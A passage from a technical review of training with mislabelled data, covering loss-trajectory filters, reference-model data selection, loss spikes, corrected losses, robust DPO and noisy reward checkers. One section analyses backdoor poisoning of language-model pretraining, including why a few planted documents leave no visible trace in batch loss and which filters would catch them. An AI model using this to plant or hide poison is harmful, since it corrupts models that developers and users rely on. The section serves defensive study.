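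| 40%, moved to the next class | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |

The failure in the last row follows from how the cut-off works. Before memorization, a network trained on data in which 40% of birds are labelled "dog" gives any bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", ignoring the small share that goes to the fake class. A mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. A bird in the fake class has a much lower margin, about −1.8, because the fake label has a probability of only 1/11. Most mislabelled birds are therefore above the cut-off, so the method keeps them. If the errors are spread over nine classes, the margin of a mislabelled bird is ln(0.044/0.6), or −2.6, which is below the cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a different way of making fake labels might handle consistent errors better, and they expect such heavy, systematic noise to be uncommon in practice.

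A filter should also do little damage when most labels are right. On the original CIFAR-100, removing the 13% of images that AUM flagged raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2%. Another method, based on repeated cross-validation, removed 27% and lowered accuracy to 61.8%, probably because it removed difficult images that were correctly labelled. On ImageNet, AUM flagged 2.7% of the images, and removing them made almost no difference. CIFAR-100's images are tiny, and some of those AUM removed may have been correctly labelled but too unclear to help training, so the gain does not mean that 13% of the labels are wrong.

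### Finding misplaced joints

Loss trajectories can also reveal errors when the annotation is a position rather than a class. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that doctors could use to assess how premature babies move. Annotators mark 12 joints in each frame, and a misplaced mark looks like a movement the baby didn't make.

The team's earlier method tracked the error of a model that predicted each joint's position. It flagged too many correct marks, because a blurred or hidden wrist is hard for the model to locate even when the annotator marked it correctly. The new method gives a network the image and the marked position, and trains it to predict the type of joint and its side of the body. A misplaced mark tends to have the wrong image content around it, so its label is harder to predict.

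The network trains for 40 epochs. For each mark, the researchers record the difference between its highest and lowest loss, and the number of epochs from the highest loss to the lowest, as a share of all epochs. In the cat-and-dog example, the second measure is 0.8 for both dogs and 0.4 for the mislabelled cat, whose loss peaks later. A clustering algorithm then divides the marks into two groups, and the researchers treat the group with the lower values as errors.

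The test used 7,563 frames of 65 babies, with errors added deliberately. For marks shifted at random, the F1 score was between 0.90 and 0.91 whether 10% or 40% of the marks were wrong. The earlier method scored between 0.56 and 0.67. When left and right were swapped, the score fell from 0.89 with 10% of the marks wrong to 0.70 with 40% wrong, because the training data contained more and more consistent evidence for the wrong side.

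They also applied the method to 14,000 images from COCO, a much more varied collection of photographs. They trained a separate pose model on these images with and without the flagged marks, then tested it on clean images and scored it by average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Misplaced marks | F1 of the filter | Pose model, all marks | Pose model, flagged marks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
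| 20% | 0.67 | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

At 10%, filtering did more harm than good. Cardinale and colleagues think the clustering algorithm tends to make groups of similar size, so when errors are rare it puts many correct marks in the error group. That is a problem for careful datasets, which usually have few errors. A cut-off based on deliberate errors, as in AUM, does not assume a group size, though nobody has tested it on these data.

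### Early-learning regularization

A developer can also use the early part of the trajectory without removing any data. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the objective that penalizes the network for abandoning its earlier predictions.

For each example, training keeps a target *t*, which is a running average of the probabilities *p* that the network has given to each class. After each new prediction, *t* becomes β*t* + (1 − β)*p*, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The higher β is, the longer early predictions keep their influence. The objective over *n* examples is then

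average loss + (λ/*n*) Σ ln(1 − ⟨*p*, *t*⟩).

Here ⟨*p*, *t*⟩ is the overlap between prediction and target, calculated by multiplying their probabilities for each class and adding the results. It approaches 1 when both strongly favour the same class. The logarithm then becomes very negative, so keeping the prediction close to the target lowers the objective. The setting λ controls the weight of this term.

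The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how an update changes the logits. For class *c*, the gradient is

*p*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub> + λ*g*<sub>c</sub>, with *g*<sub>c</sub> = *p*<sub>c</sub>(⟨*p*, *t*⟩ − *t*<sub>c</sub>)/(1 − ⟨*p*, *t*⟩),

where *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. A positive value lowers the logit for that class and a negative value raises it. With λ = 1, some invented cases come out like this:

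- **A cat labelled "dog".** The prediction is 0.8 for "cat" and the target 0.9. The ordinary gradient for "cat" is +0.80, which pushes the network away from the right answer. The added term is −0.49, leaving +0.31. With λ at about 1.6, the two would cancel.
- **A cat labelled "cat", already learned.** The prediction is 0.99 and the target 0.95. The ordinary gradient is only −0.01, and the added term makes it −0.16.
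- **A difficult dog labelled "dog".** The prediction and target are both 0.4 for "dog". The ordinary gradient for "dog" is −0.60, and the added term changes it to −0.50, so the network still learns the label almost as fast.

The second case matters because correctly labelled examples normally stop contributing to the updates once the network has learned them, so the wrong labels then dominate. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, if the number of dimensions is large enough relative to the number of points. On several benchmarks, their method did about as well as the best methods of the time.

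But if the early predictions are wrong, the targets are wrong too. With pair flips, a network may begin to learn the wrong labels in the first epoch, and the added term would then preserve the error. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* found a similar problem in methods that use a network's predictions to correct labels. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labelling errors, it looked at the images whose loss suggested a correct label. The network's prediction matched the given label for 99.7% of these images but the true label for only 74.7%.

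### True classes after memorization

Even after a network has memorized almost all the wrong labels, its internal layers can contain useful information about the true classes. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of image classifier on data with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the labels randomly redrawn. They stopped training each network once it had fitted at least 99% of its training labels or reached 500 epochs.

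At intervals during training, they took one layer's outputs for all the training images with a given label, including the mislabelled ones, and found the main direction of those outputs. They then assigned each test image to the class whose direction was closest to that of the image's own output. With 20% to 80% of the labels redrawn, this simple classifier's accuracy usually rose with the network's early in training, then fell much less than the network's as memorization set in. This is probably because the outputs for randomly mislabelled images point in many directions, so the correct examples still determine the main one.

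Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the weights of the network's final layer with these directions. In most cases, this raised test accuracy without further training or trusted labels. When they resumed normal training on the same data, much of the gain often disappeared.

ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, was an exception. Its later layers gave no better results than the network itself, so replacing the final weights did not help. A more flexible version of the classifier did well on its early layers. This fits a measurement in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, which also used ResNet-18, with half of CIFAR-10's labels subject to random noise. In an early layer, 29% of mislabelled images were closer to the centre of their labelled class than to that of their true class, compared with 99.7% in the last group of layers.

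It is also unclear how much of this information comes from training. The simple classifiers did far better than chance on networks with random, untrained parameters, and in a few cases with 60% or 80% corruption, they did better on the untrained network than on the trained one. So some of the information the classifiers recover is probably in the images themselves. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

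### Costs and sensitivity

Recording trajectories requires little storage if the developer only wants a summary. AUM needs one running total per example. Early-learning regularization needs a probability for every class for each example, so a million images with 1,000 classes require storing a billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Filters that use trajectories need more computation because they require a training run before the real one. The two partial runs for AUM take about as long as one normal run. The extra run can sometimes use a smaller network. Toneva and colleagues ranked images with a network that trained in 2 hours, then used the ranking to remove 30% of the data for a larger network that took 8 hours. The larger network performed nearly as well as it did when trained on the full set.

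The results also depend on the training settings. A drop in the learning rate lets a network settle and memorize, so AUM stops before the drop. Data augmentation, randomly flipping and cropping each image during training, makes individual images harder to memorize. With 40% random label noise on CIFAR-10, removing the images flagged by AUM gave 88% accuracy with augmentation and 80% without, although augmentation also improves accuracy in ordinary training. Dataset size may also matter. AUM flagged 16.7% of a 100,000-image sample of Clothing1M but only 10.7% of the full set, possibly because networks take longer to memorize a large dataset.

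AUM ranked examples in nearly the same order across networks of different depth and design, with a rank correlation of 98%. On WinoGrande, confidence and variability had correlations of at least 0.75 between runs of the same model from different random starting points, so individual examples could still move from one region of the data map to another.

All of these methods require the network to process each example several times. Language-model pretraining often makes only one pass through most of its data, so a document may have a single loss value and no trajectory.

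## Loss signals in language-model pretraining

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining run in which a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens from a collection of 450 billion, without repeating any document. For most of the run, a batch contained 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents. Each document used in training contributed to only one of the run's 80,957 updates, so individual documents had no loss trajectory across repeated exposures.

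One advantage of a single pass for finding bad examples is that the trainer computes each document's loss before the model learns from it. Unless a near-copy came earlier, the model can't have memorized the text, so the loss is out-of-sample. Confident learning has to train several extra models to achieve this.

Losses from different points in a training run are hard to compare. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, the loss on held-out text fell from 3.09 after 10 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end. A document with a loss of 2.8 would look easy early in that run and difficult near the end. A developer can allow for this by comparing each document with others in the same batch, or by scoring all documents with one fixed model.

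Loss can also be compared across similar documents instead of across repeated views of the same one. If a corpus contains many Icelandic pages, the later ones should have a lower loss than the earlier ones, because the model has learned some Icelandic in between. Loss does not fall in this way on pages of random characters. But this comparison needs many documents of the same kind, so it doesn't help with a single odd page.

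### Text without a correct label

An image classifier can reach a loss near zero on a correctly labelled picture, but much text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If a sentence begins "The meeting is on" and the next word is equally likely to be any of the seven days of the week, the best possible average loss on that word is ln 7, or about 1.9, even though none of the seven would be an error.

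A document with a high loss may be rubbish, such as a damaged file, but it may also contain facts that appear almost nowhere else, or be in a language that is new to the model. A developer who removed the documents with the highest loss would discard all of these.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, measured how the loss on individual tokens changes during training. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on the same 320,000 or so validation tokens. The loss was low throughout for 51% of these tokens and fell noticeably for 26%. It stayed high for 11%, probably because those tokens are inherently hard to predict, and rose for the remaining 12%. The smooth fall in average loss therefore came mostly from about a quarter of the tokens.

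### Subtracting the loss of a reference model

A second model can help separate text worth learning from text that is merely unpredictable. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea as reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* and tested it on image and text classification.

Ideally, the developer would train on the example that most reduces the loss on a held-out dataset *H*. Finding it by trying every candidate would take far too much computation. Mindermann and colleagues used Bayes' rule to turn the problem round. Instead of measuring how much an example helps to predict the held-out data, they measure how much the held-out data help to predict the example. For an input *x* with label *y*, and a model that has trained on data *D* so far, the score is

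*L*(*y* | *x*; *D*) − *L*(*y* | *x*; *D*, *H*).

The first term is the current model's loss. The second is the loss of a model that has also trained on *H*. That model would need updating after every step, so the method uses the loss of a smaller model trained only on *H* instead. This reference model can score the whole dataset once, in advance. During training, the developer draws a large batch, computes the current loss of each example, subtracts the reference loss, and trains on the examples with the largest differences.

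For text, *x* is the preceding text and *y* is the next token. These invented figures show three cases, with losses averaged over the tokens of a passage.

| Passage | Current model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a rule that the current model has not learned | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Random tokens | 12.1 | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| Cookie notice that both models know by heart | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

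Selecting the text with the highest loss would choose the random tokens, and selecting the text with the lowest loss would choose the cookie notice. Subtracting the reference model's loss from the training model's loss picks out the explanation, because the reference model's lower loss shows that the text contains something learnable.

If the reference data contain no Icelandic, an Icelandic page might have a loss of 7 under both models. The difference between the two losses is then close to zero, so the method treats the page like random tokens. Mindermann and colleagues partly intend this, since they want the model to do well on data that resemble the held-out set. A developer who wants the model to learn Icelandic has to include some in the reference data.

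On Clothing1M, the shopping images with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS reached a target accuracy in 18 times fewer updates than ordinary shuffling, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The reference model had trained on a tenth of the same noisy data and was only 62% accurate. Reference data therefore don't have to be clean if the errors are random, because no model can learn to predict random errors. But a reference model would learn a consistent error, and subtracting its loss would then make examples with that error score as worth learning.

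The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in updates. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that computing an example's loss takes at most a third of the computation needed to train on it. If a developer keeps one example in ten, scoring would therefore take up to 3.3 times as much computation as the updates. At that limit, 18 times fewer updates would mean only about four times less computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) also lists the computation needed to train the reference model and run it over the whole dataset, although several training runs can share that work.

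### Choosing tokens instead of documents

Lin and colleagues applied the same subtraction to individual tokens:

1. Train a reference model on curated text. For mathematics, they used 500 million tokens, partly written by GPT models.
2. Compute the reference model's loss on every token of a larger corpus.
3. In each batch, train only on the 60% or 70% of tokens whose current loss exceeds the reference loss by the most.

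The model still receives the other tokens as context, but they do not affect the update. If a web page explains a derivative and then gives the username of the person who posted it, the method can keep the explanation and ignore the username, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard both.

After training on mathematical web pages in this way, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine sets of mathematics questions, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. Mistral-7B, a larger model, averaged 66.2% compared with 55.8%. Part of the gain may come from the curated text, which guided the selection but wasn't used in the ordinary runs. These models had already been pretrained, so the results don't show how well the method works when training from scratch.

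Neither method was designed to stop an attacker, but subtraction might help against some backdoors. A reference model trained on clean text would give the planted response a high loss. If the response was predictable, the current model's loss on it would be lower once it had learned the backdoor, so the difference would be negative and the method would ignore those tokens. This defence would need testing, and it would fail if the poison had also reached the reference data.

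### Data selection in recent training runs

*ssToken* (2025) adapts Lin and colleagues' approach to fine-tuning. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, point out that newer methods of choosing data during training score documents by their gradients, which takes as much computation as training on them. They instead train a small linear model to predict the score from a fixed numerical summary of each document. Token selection can also be used to keep a model from learning about a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier picks out tokens on that subject, and the trainer leaves them out of the loss.

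Open reports on full pretraining runs describe simpler choices, mostly made before training starts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2's data mix, which is over 95% web text and comes mainly from DCLM, a public collection already filtered by a quality classifier. Donaghy and colleagues also took most of their text from DCLM, and added web pages that another classifier had rated as educational, keeping about a quarter of that source. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes choosing the data mix by predicting benchmark scores. Selection against a reference model seems to have remained mainly a research technique.

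Large models may also need less filtering of ordinary junk text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models are highly robust to such text and can learn from very noisy data. This robustness does not extend to backdoors, whose planted examples all train the model to give the same response.

### Loss spikes

Although most developers do not use per-document losses, they do watch the run-level loss for spikes. A spike is a sudden jump in a curve that otherwise falls smoothly. The K2-Horizon developers detect spikes by calculating

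*z* = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × rolling median absolute deviation),

where the rolling window covers the preceding 1% of the run. The denominator estimates the size of an ordinary fluctuation. A spike starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one harmless case, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a *z* of about 15. An ordinary fluctuation at that point was therefore about 0.012.

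The best-known evidence against bad data as the cause of loss spikes comes from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in 2022. Its loss spiked roughly 20 times during training. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that after each spike, the developers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and continued without the data around the spike. According to *ZClip* (2025), they skipped several hundred batches each time. When they replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, no spikes occurred, which *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites as a sign that problematic examples alone cannot be the cause. The PaLM developers attributed the spikes to combinations of particular batches with a particular state of the model's parameters.

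The K2-Horizon runs included pairs of models trained on identical batches in the same order. In one pair, the 3.7-billion-parameter model had 226 loss spikes and the 36-billion-parameter model had 33. In the other, the 7-billion-parameter model had 509 and the 32-billion-parameter model had 105. These counts include stretches of training that the developers later discarded. The models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not identify why the counts differ, but it rules out the simple explanation that certain batches always produce a spike.

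Loss spikes in the largest K2-Horizon model depended heavily on the state of the model. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. When they resumed from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without a spike. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the developers restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before they got past the spikes by using an earlier checkpoint.

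Some spikes come from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When gradients have been small for a while, this average shrinks and the updates can become too large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that the average for some layers declined before each of seven spikes in a small transformer. Making the average respond faster to new gradients reduced the spikes.

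### Clipping, skipping and repeated text

Gradient clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. If the gradient's length, or norm, exceeds a threshold, usually 1, the trainer shrinks the gradient to that length without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, the trainer divides a gradient with a norm of 5 by 5. Donaghy and colleagues clipped only 0.16% of updates after the initial phase of their run. They also skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. "ZClip" proposes a threshold that adapts to recent gradients.

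Clipping shrinks the contributions of good and bad examples in a batch equally, so it does not remove the influence of the bad ones. A single bad document in a batch of thousands will also rarely push the norm over the threshold. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) notes that clipping does not generally protect against noisy labels. It describes an experiment in which a self-adjusting optimizer was used to train on CIFAR-10, with four long stretches of random images and labels inserted. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. Between them, the optimizer tried reducing the effect of high losses and then clipping. It later added a rule that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones. Such a rule can detect this kind of corruption because the random data fills whole batches.

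Skipping data after a loss spike does not test the data's quality. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) explains that the developers of Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, skip the affected update but return its data to later batches at random. If the spike continues, they temporarily lower the learning rate. They distinguish narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark scores to near chance.

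Data can contribute to instability. The OLMo 2 developers found many long repetitions of the same short sequence in batches where spikes occurred. They removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row, and the trainer ignored any remaining repetitions when computing the loss. In a test of this second safeguard, many but not all gradient spikes disappeared.

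Even here, the data were only part of the cause. The same repeated sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. A filter for high-loss documents would probably miss these sequences, because repeated text becomes easy to predict after the first few repetitions.

### One planted document in a batch

A smooth training curve says even less about poisoning than a spike says about bad data. In the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues added between 400 and 900 random tokens to each planted document, or 650 on average. Suppose a batch contains 4 million tokens and one such document, and each random token has a loss 9.5 above the average. The batch loss then rises by

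650 × 9.5 / 4,000,000 = 0.0015.

The exact number of random tokens makes little difference. Even if all 1,680 tokens of an average planted document were random, the increase would be only 0.004.

By comparison, the loss in the largest K2-Horizon run ordinarily fluctuated by about 0.012, even though its batches were eight times as large, which should make the average steadier. At that level of noise, about 40 planted documents would have to fall in the same batch to cause a visible spike. An attacker's 250 documents, spread at random over 260 billion tokens, would average only one per 260 batches.

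Slower changes in the training loss are even larger. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, the loss averaged over 2,000 steps rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens. The model was improving during this period, since its loss on a fixed held-out set fell from 2.65 to 2.61. They attribute the rise to changes in the mix of documents and use the training curve only to check that training is stable.

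The same planted document stands out when its loss is measured separately. Suppose it has 250 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 2.6, followed by 650 random tokens with an average loss of 12.1. The document's average loss is then 9.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary text. This gap of 6.9 is more than 4,000 times the change in the batch loss, because the batch holds more than 4,000 documents of this length.

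A perplexity filter could therefore find the document before training, and the filter's model can be small. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) says the standard approach uses a model with 137 million parameters. The main training run also computes the necessary losses, so a developer could record them per document. Storing one four-byte loss for each of the roughly 300 million documents in Donaghy and colleagues' run would take about 1.2 gigabytes. The trainer could also leave a suspicious document out of the update, as OLMo 2's trainer does with repeated sequences.

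If a training run is exactly repeatable, an auditor could later recover losses on individual documents that nobody recorded at the time. Donaghy and colleagues published their data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and designed the training so that others can replay any step and get identical results. An auditor could therefore replay the step that used a particular document and measure the model's loss on it. The replay itself proves only that the model came from the published data, which may still contain poison.

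In practice, many developers do not use even a simple perplexity filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how well published poison survives data cleaning. When the poison was film or product reviews containing a rare trigger word, individual filters removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned text than of the clean text. The whole difference came from the perplexity filter, which the published cleaning pipelines leave out.

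"Anti-AI in the Wild" also applied DCLM's quality classifier to text from Poison Fountain, the campaign that feeds faulty data to AI companies' crawlers. The classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

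## Correcting the objective for wrong labels, preferences and rewards

A developer can keep all the examples, rather than deciding which to trust, and change the objective so that wrong labels cancel out on average or have less influence. This needs little extra computation and doesn't throw away difficult examples. Most of these methods require the developer to know how often labels are wrong, but not which ones.

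### An unbiased loss for two classes

Suppose a spam filter trains on emails, some of which have the wrong label. A spam email has the label "ordinary" with probability *e*<sub>s</sub>, and an ordinary email has the label "spam" with probability *e*<sub>o</sub>. For a given email, the filter's loss is ℓ<sub>s</sub> if the label is "spam" and ℓ<sub>o</sub> if it is "ordinary".

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues worked out how to replace these with two corrected losses, *A* for the label "spam" and *B* for the label "ordinary", whose average over the labelling errors equals the loss on the true label. For spam and ordinary emails respectively, this requires

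(1 − *e*<sub>s</sub>)*A* + *e*<sub>s</sub>*B* = ℓ<sub>s</sub>

*e*<sub>o</sub>*A* + (1 − *e*<sub>o</sub>)*B* = ℓ<sub>o</sub>.

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

*A* = ((1 − *e*<sub>o</sub>)ℓ<sub>s</sub> − *e*<sub>s</sub>ℓ<sub>o</sub>) / (1 − *e*<sub>s</sub> − *e*<sub>o</sub>)

*B* = ((1 − *e*<sub>s</sub>)ℓ<sub>o</sub> − *e*<sub>o</sub>ℓ<sub>s</sub>) / (1 − *e*<sub>s</sub> − *e*<sub>o</sub>).

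Substituting *A* and *B* into the first equation confirms it, because the ℓ<sub>o</sub> terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ<sub>s</sub> is ((1 − *e*<sub>s</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>o</sub>) − *e*<sub>s</sub>*e*<sub>o</sub>) / (1 − *e*<sub>s</sub> − *e*<sub>o</sub>), which equals 1. The same check works for the second equation.

For example, suppose *e*<sub>s</sub> is 0.1, *e*<sub>o</sub> is 0.3, and the model gives an email a 0.8 probability of being spam. The uncorrected losses are 0.22 for the label "spam" and 1.61 for "ordinary", and the corrected ones are −0.01 and 2.30. If the email really is spam, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.22. If it is not, the average is 0.3 × (−0.01) + 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.61. Each average matches the uncorrected loss for the true label. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected loss can be negative even when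 the original loss cannot.

The two rates need not be equal. People who tag photographs often overlook a tag but seldom add a false one, and *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats this as a special case of the same problem. If there are no false tags, the correction changes only the loss for tags that are present.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes estimating the noise rates as the bottleneck in practice, because it requires clean labels, several labels per example or further assumptions.

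### Transition matrices for more classes

With more than two classes, the developer needs the whole transition matrix *T*, which can be used in two ways. The backward correction extends the method above by multiplying the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of *T*. The forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss formula. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) describes it as an extra layer with fixed weights that converts the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the observed labels.

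Suppose 30% of cats have the label "dog" and all other labels are correct. The network gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The extra layer converts these to 0.63 for the label "cat", 0.32 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". If the label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.32, or 1.1, instead of 3.0 without the layer. The network can therefore keep recognising the cat without a large penalty. After training, the developer removes the extra layer.

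A transition matrix for 10 classes has 90 error rates to estimate, and one for 1,000 classes has 999,000. The correction can also do more harm than good, as it did with heavy pair flips in Han and colleagues' tests. Open-ended text has no fixed list of classes, which is why *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes transition matrices as unsuitable for training language models to solve problems.

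### Losses with an upper limit

Some losses tolerate label errors without needing an estimate of the error rate. One is the mean absolute error, which is equivalent to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the given label. Summed over all *k* possible labels, this loss equals *k* − 1 whatever the network predicts. If the errors are symmetric, the average loss on noisy labels is therefore a fixed number plus a multiple of the clean loss. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, it is 0.4 + 0.56 × (clean loss), so the same parameters minimise both losses. In theory, this holds for ten classes as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. At 90%, a picture is no more likely to be labelled with its true class than with any other.

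Cross-entropy, the usual loss −ln *p*, has no such property and no upper limit, so a few confident disagreements can dominate training. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

(1 − *p*<sup>*q*</sup>)/*q*, with *q* between 0 and 1.

At *q* = 1 this loss is 1 − *p*, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. With *q* = 0.7, the loss never exceeds 1.43. At *p* = 0.01 it is 1.37, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy.

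*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) showed that, for a given example, the gradients of these losses all point in the same direction and differ only in size. The gradient is scaled by 1 − *p* for cross-entropy, *p*<sup>*q*</sup>(1 − *p*) for the generalized version and *p*(1 − *p*) for the absolute error.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, *q* = 0.7 | Absolute error |
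|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the network assigns a probability of 0.01 to an example's given label, the example has about 25 times less influence under the generalized loss than under cross-entropy. This reduces the influence of mislabelled examples, but also of difficult examples with correct labels, which the network then learns more slowly.

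With 100 classes, every example starts out this way, because an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Ou and Zhang got a test accuracy of 71.0% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with the generalized loss and 9.9% with the absolute error. The network trained with the absolute error reached only 10.3% on the training images, so it had barely learned anything. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, all three losses gave accuracies between 91.9% and 93.0%. Ou and Zhang could recover much of the lost accuracy by adapting the weights to the number of classes. They also found that changing the learning-rate schedule could make a robust loss vulnerable to noise or make cross-entropy look robust, so robustness does not depend on the loss alone.

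### Preferences between two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same request, where an annotator has chosen one and rejected the other. It measures how much each answer's probability has changed since the start of this training, and converts the difference between the two changes into a probability that the chosen answer is better. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of that probability, so training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

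A wrong preference is a binary label error, so the unbiased loss carries over. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference has the same probability ε of being reversed. Setting both error rates to ε gives

((1 − ε) *L*(chosen over rejected) − ε *L*(rejected over chosen)) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.74. The loss is then 0.30 for the correct preference and 1.35 for the reversed one. If the annotator chose correctly, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35)/0.6 = −0.05. If the annotator chose wrongly, it is (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30)/0.6 = 1.70. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, the same as the loss for the correct preference.

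An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and omits the division. This discourages overconfidence in any preference, but the average loss no longer equals the clean loss.

The correction also changes how strongly each pair influences training. Ordinary DPO weights a pair by the probability that the model gives to the opposite preference, which is 0.26 in the example with the correct label. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in the example, to every weight. This strengthens the updates from wrong preferences as well as right ones, so the method relies on the right ones being more common. The weight never falls below 0.33, so training keeps updating the model on a pair however well the model has learned it. A model that can memorize each pair separately could therefore drive the corrected loss ever further below zero. The guarantee that errors cancel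 applies to a model that has not adapted to the individual mistakes.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs and reversed 40% of them. Another model scored the reviews, with roughly 1 as the best possible score. With the reversed pairs, robust DPO averaged 0.99, ordinary DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Ordinary DPO on clean data also averaged 0.99. The test was favourable because the researchers knew the error rate, reversed pairs at random and had removed pairs of similar quality. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, mention later studies of noisy preferences, including a 2026 analysis of errors that depend on features of the data, which are closer to the errors annotators make.

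### Why heavy noise makes the correction unstable

The average corrected loss is right at any error rate below one half, but the individual values spread further apart as the rate rises. In this example, the two possible values differ by (1.35 − 0.30)/(1 − 2ε), and the denominator shrinks to zero as ε approaches 0.5.

| Error rate ε | Corrected loss, right preference | Corrected loss, wrong preference | Standard deviation | Data needed, relative to clean data |
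|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 1.70 | 0.7 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | −1.80 | 3.45 | 2.6 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | −4.43 | 6.08 | 5.2 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | −25.4 | 27.1 | 26 | 2,500 times |

Every row averages 0.30, but in the last row the method has to estimate that average from values near −25 and +27. The final column uses Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data. When ε is exactly one half, the preferences contain no information about which answer is better, so no correction can recover any.

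### Rewards from a checker that makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Differences in notation often caused these errors. Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

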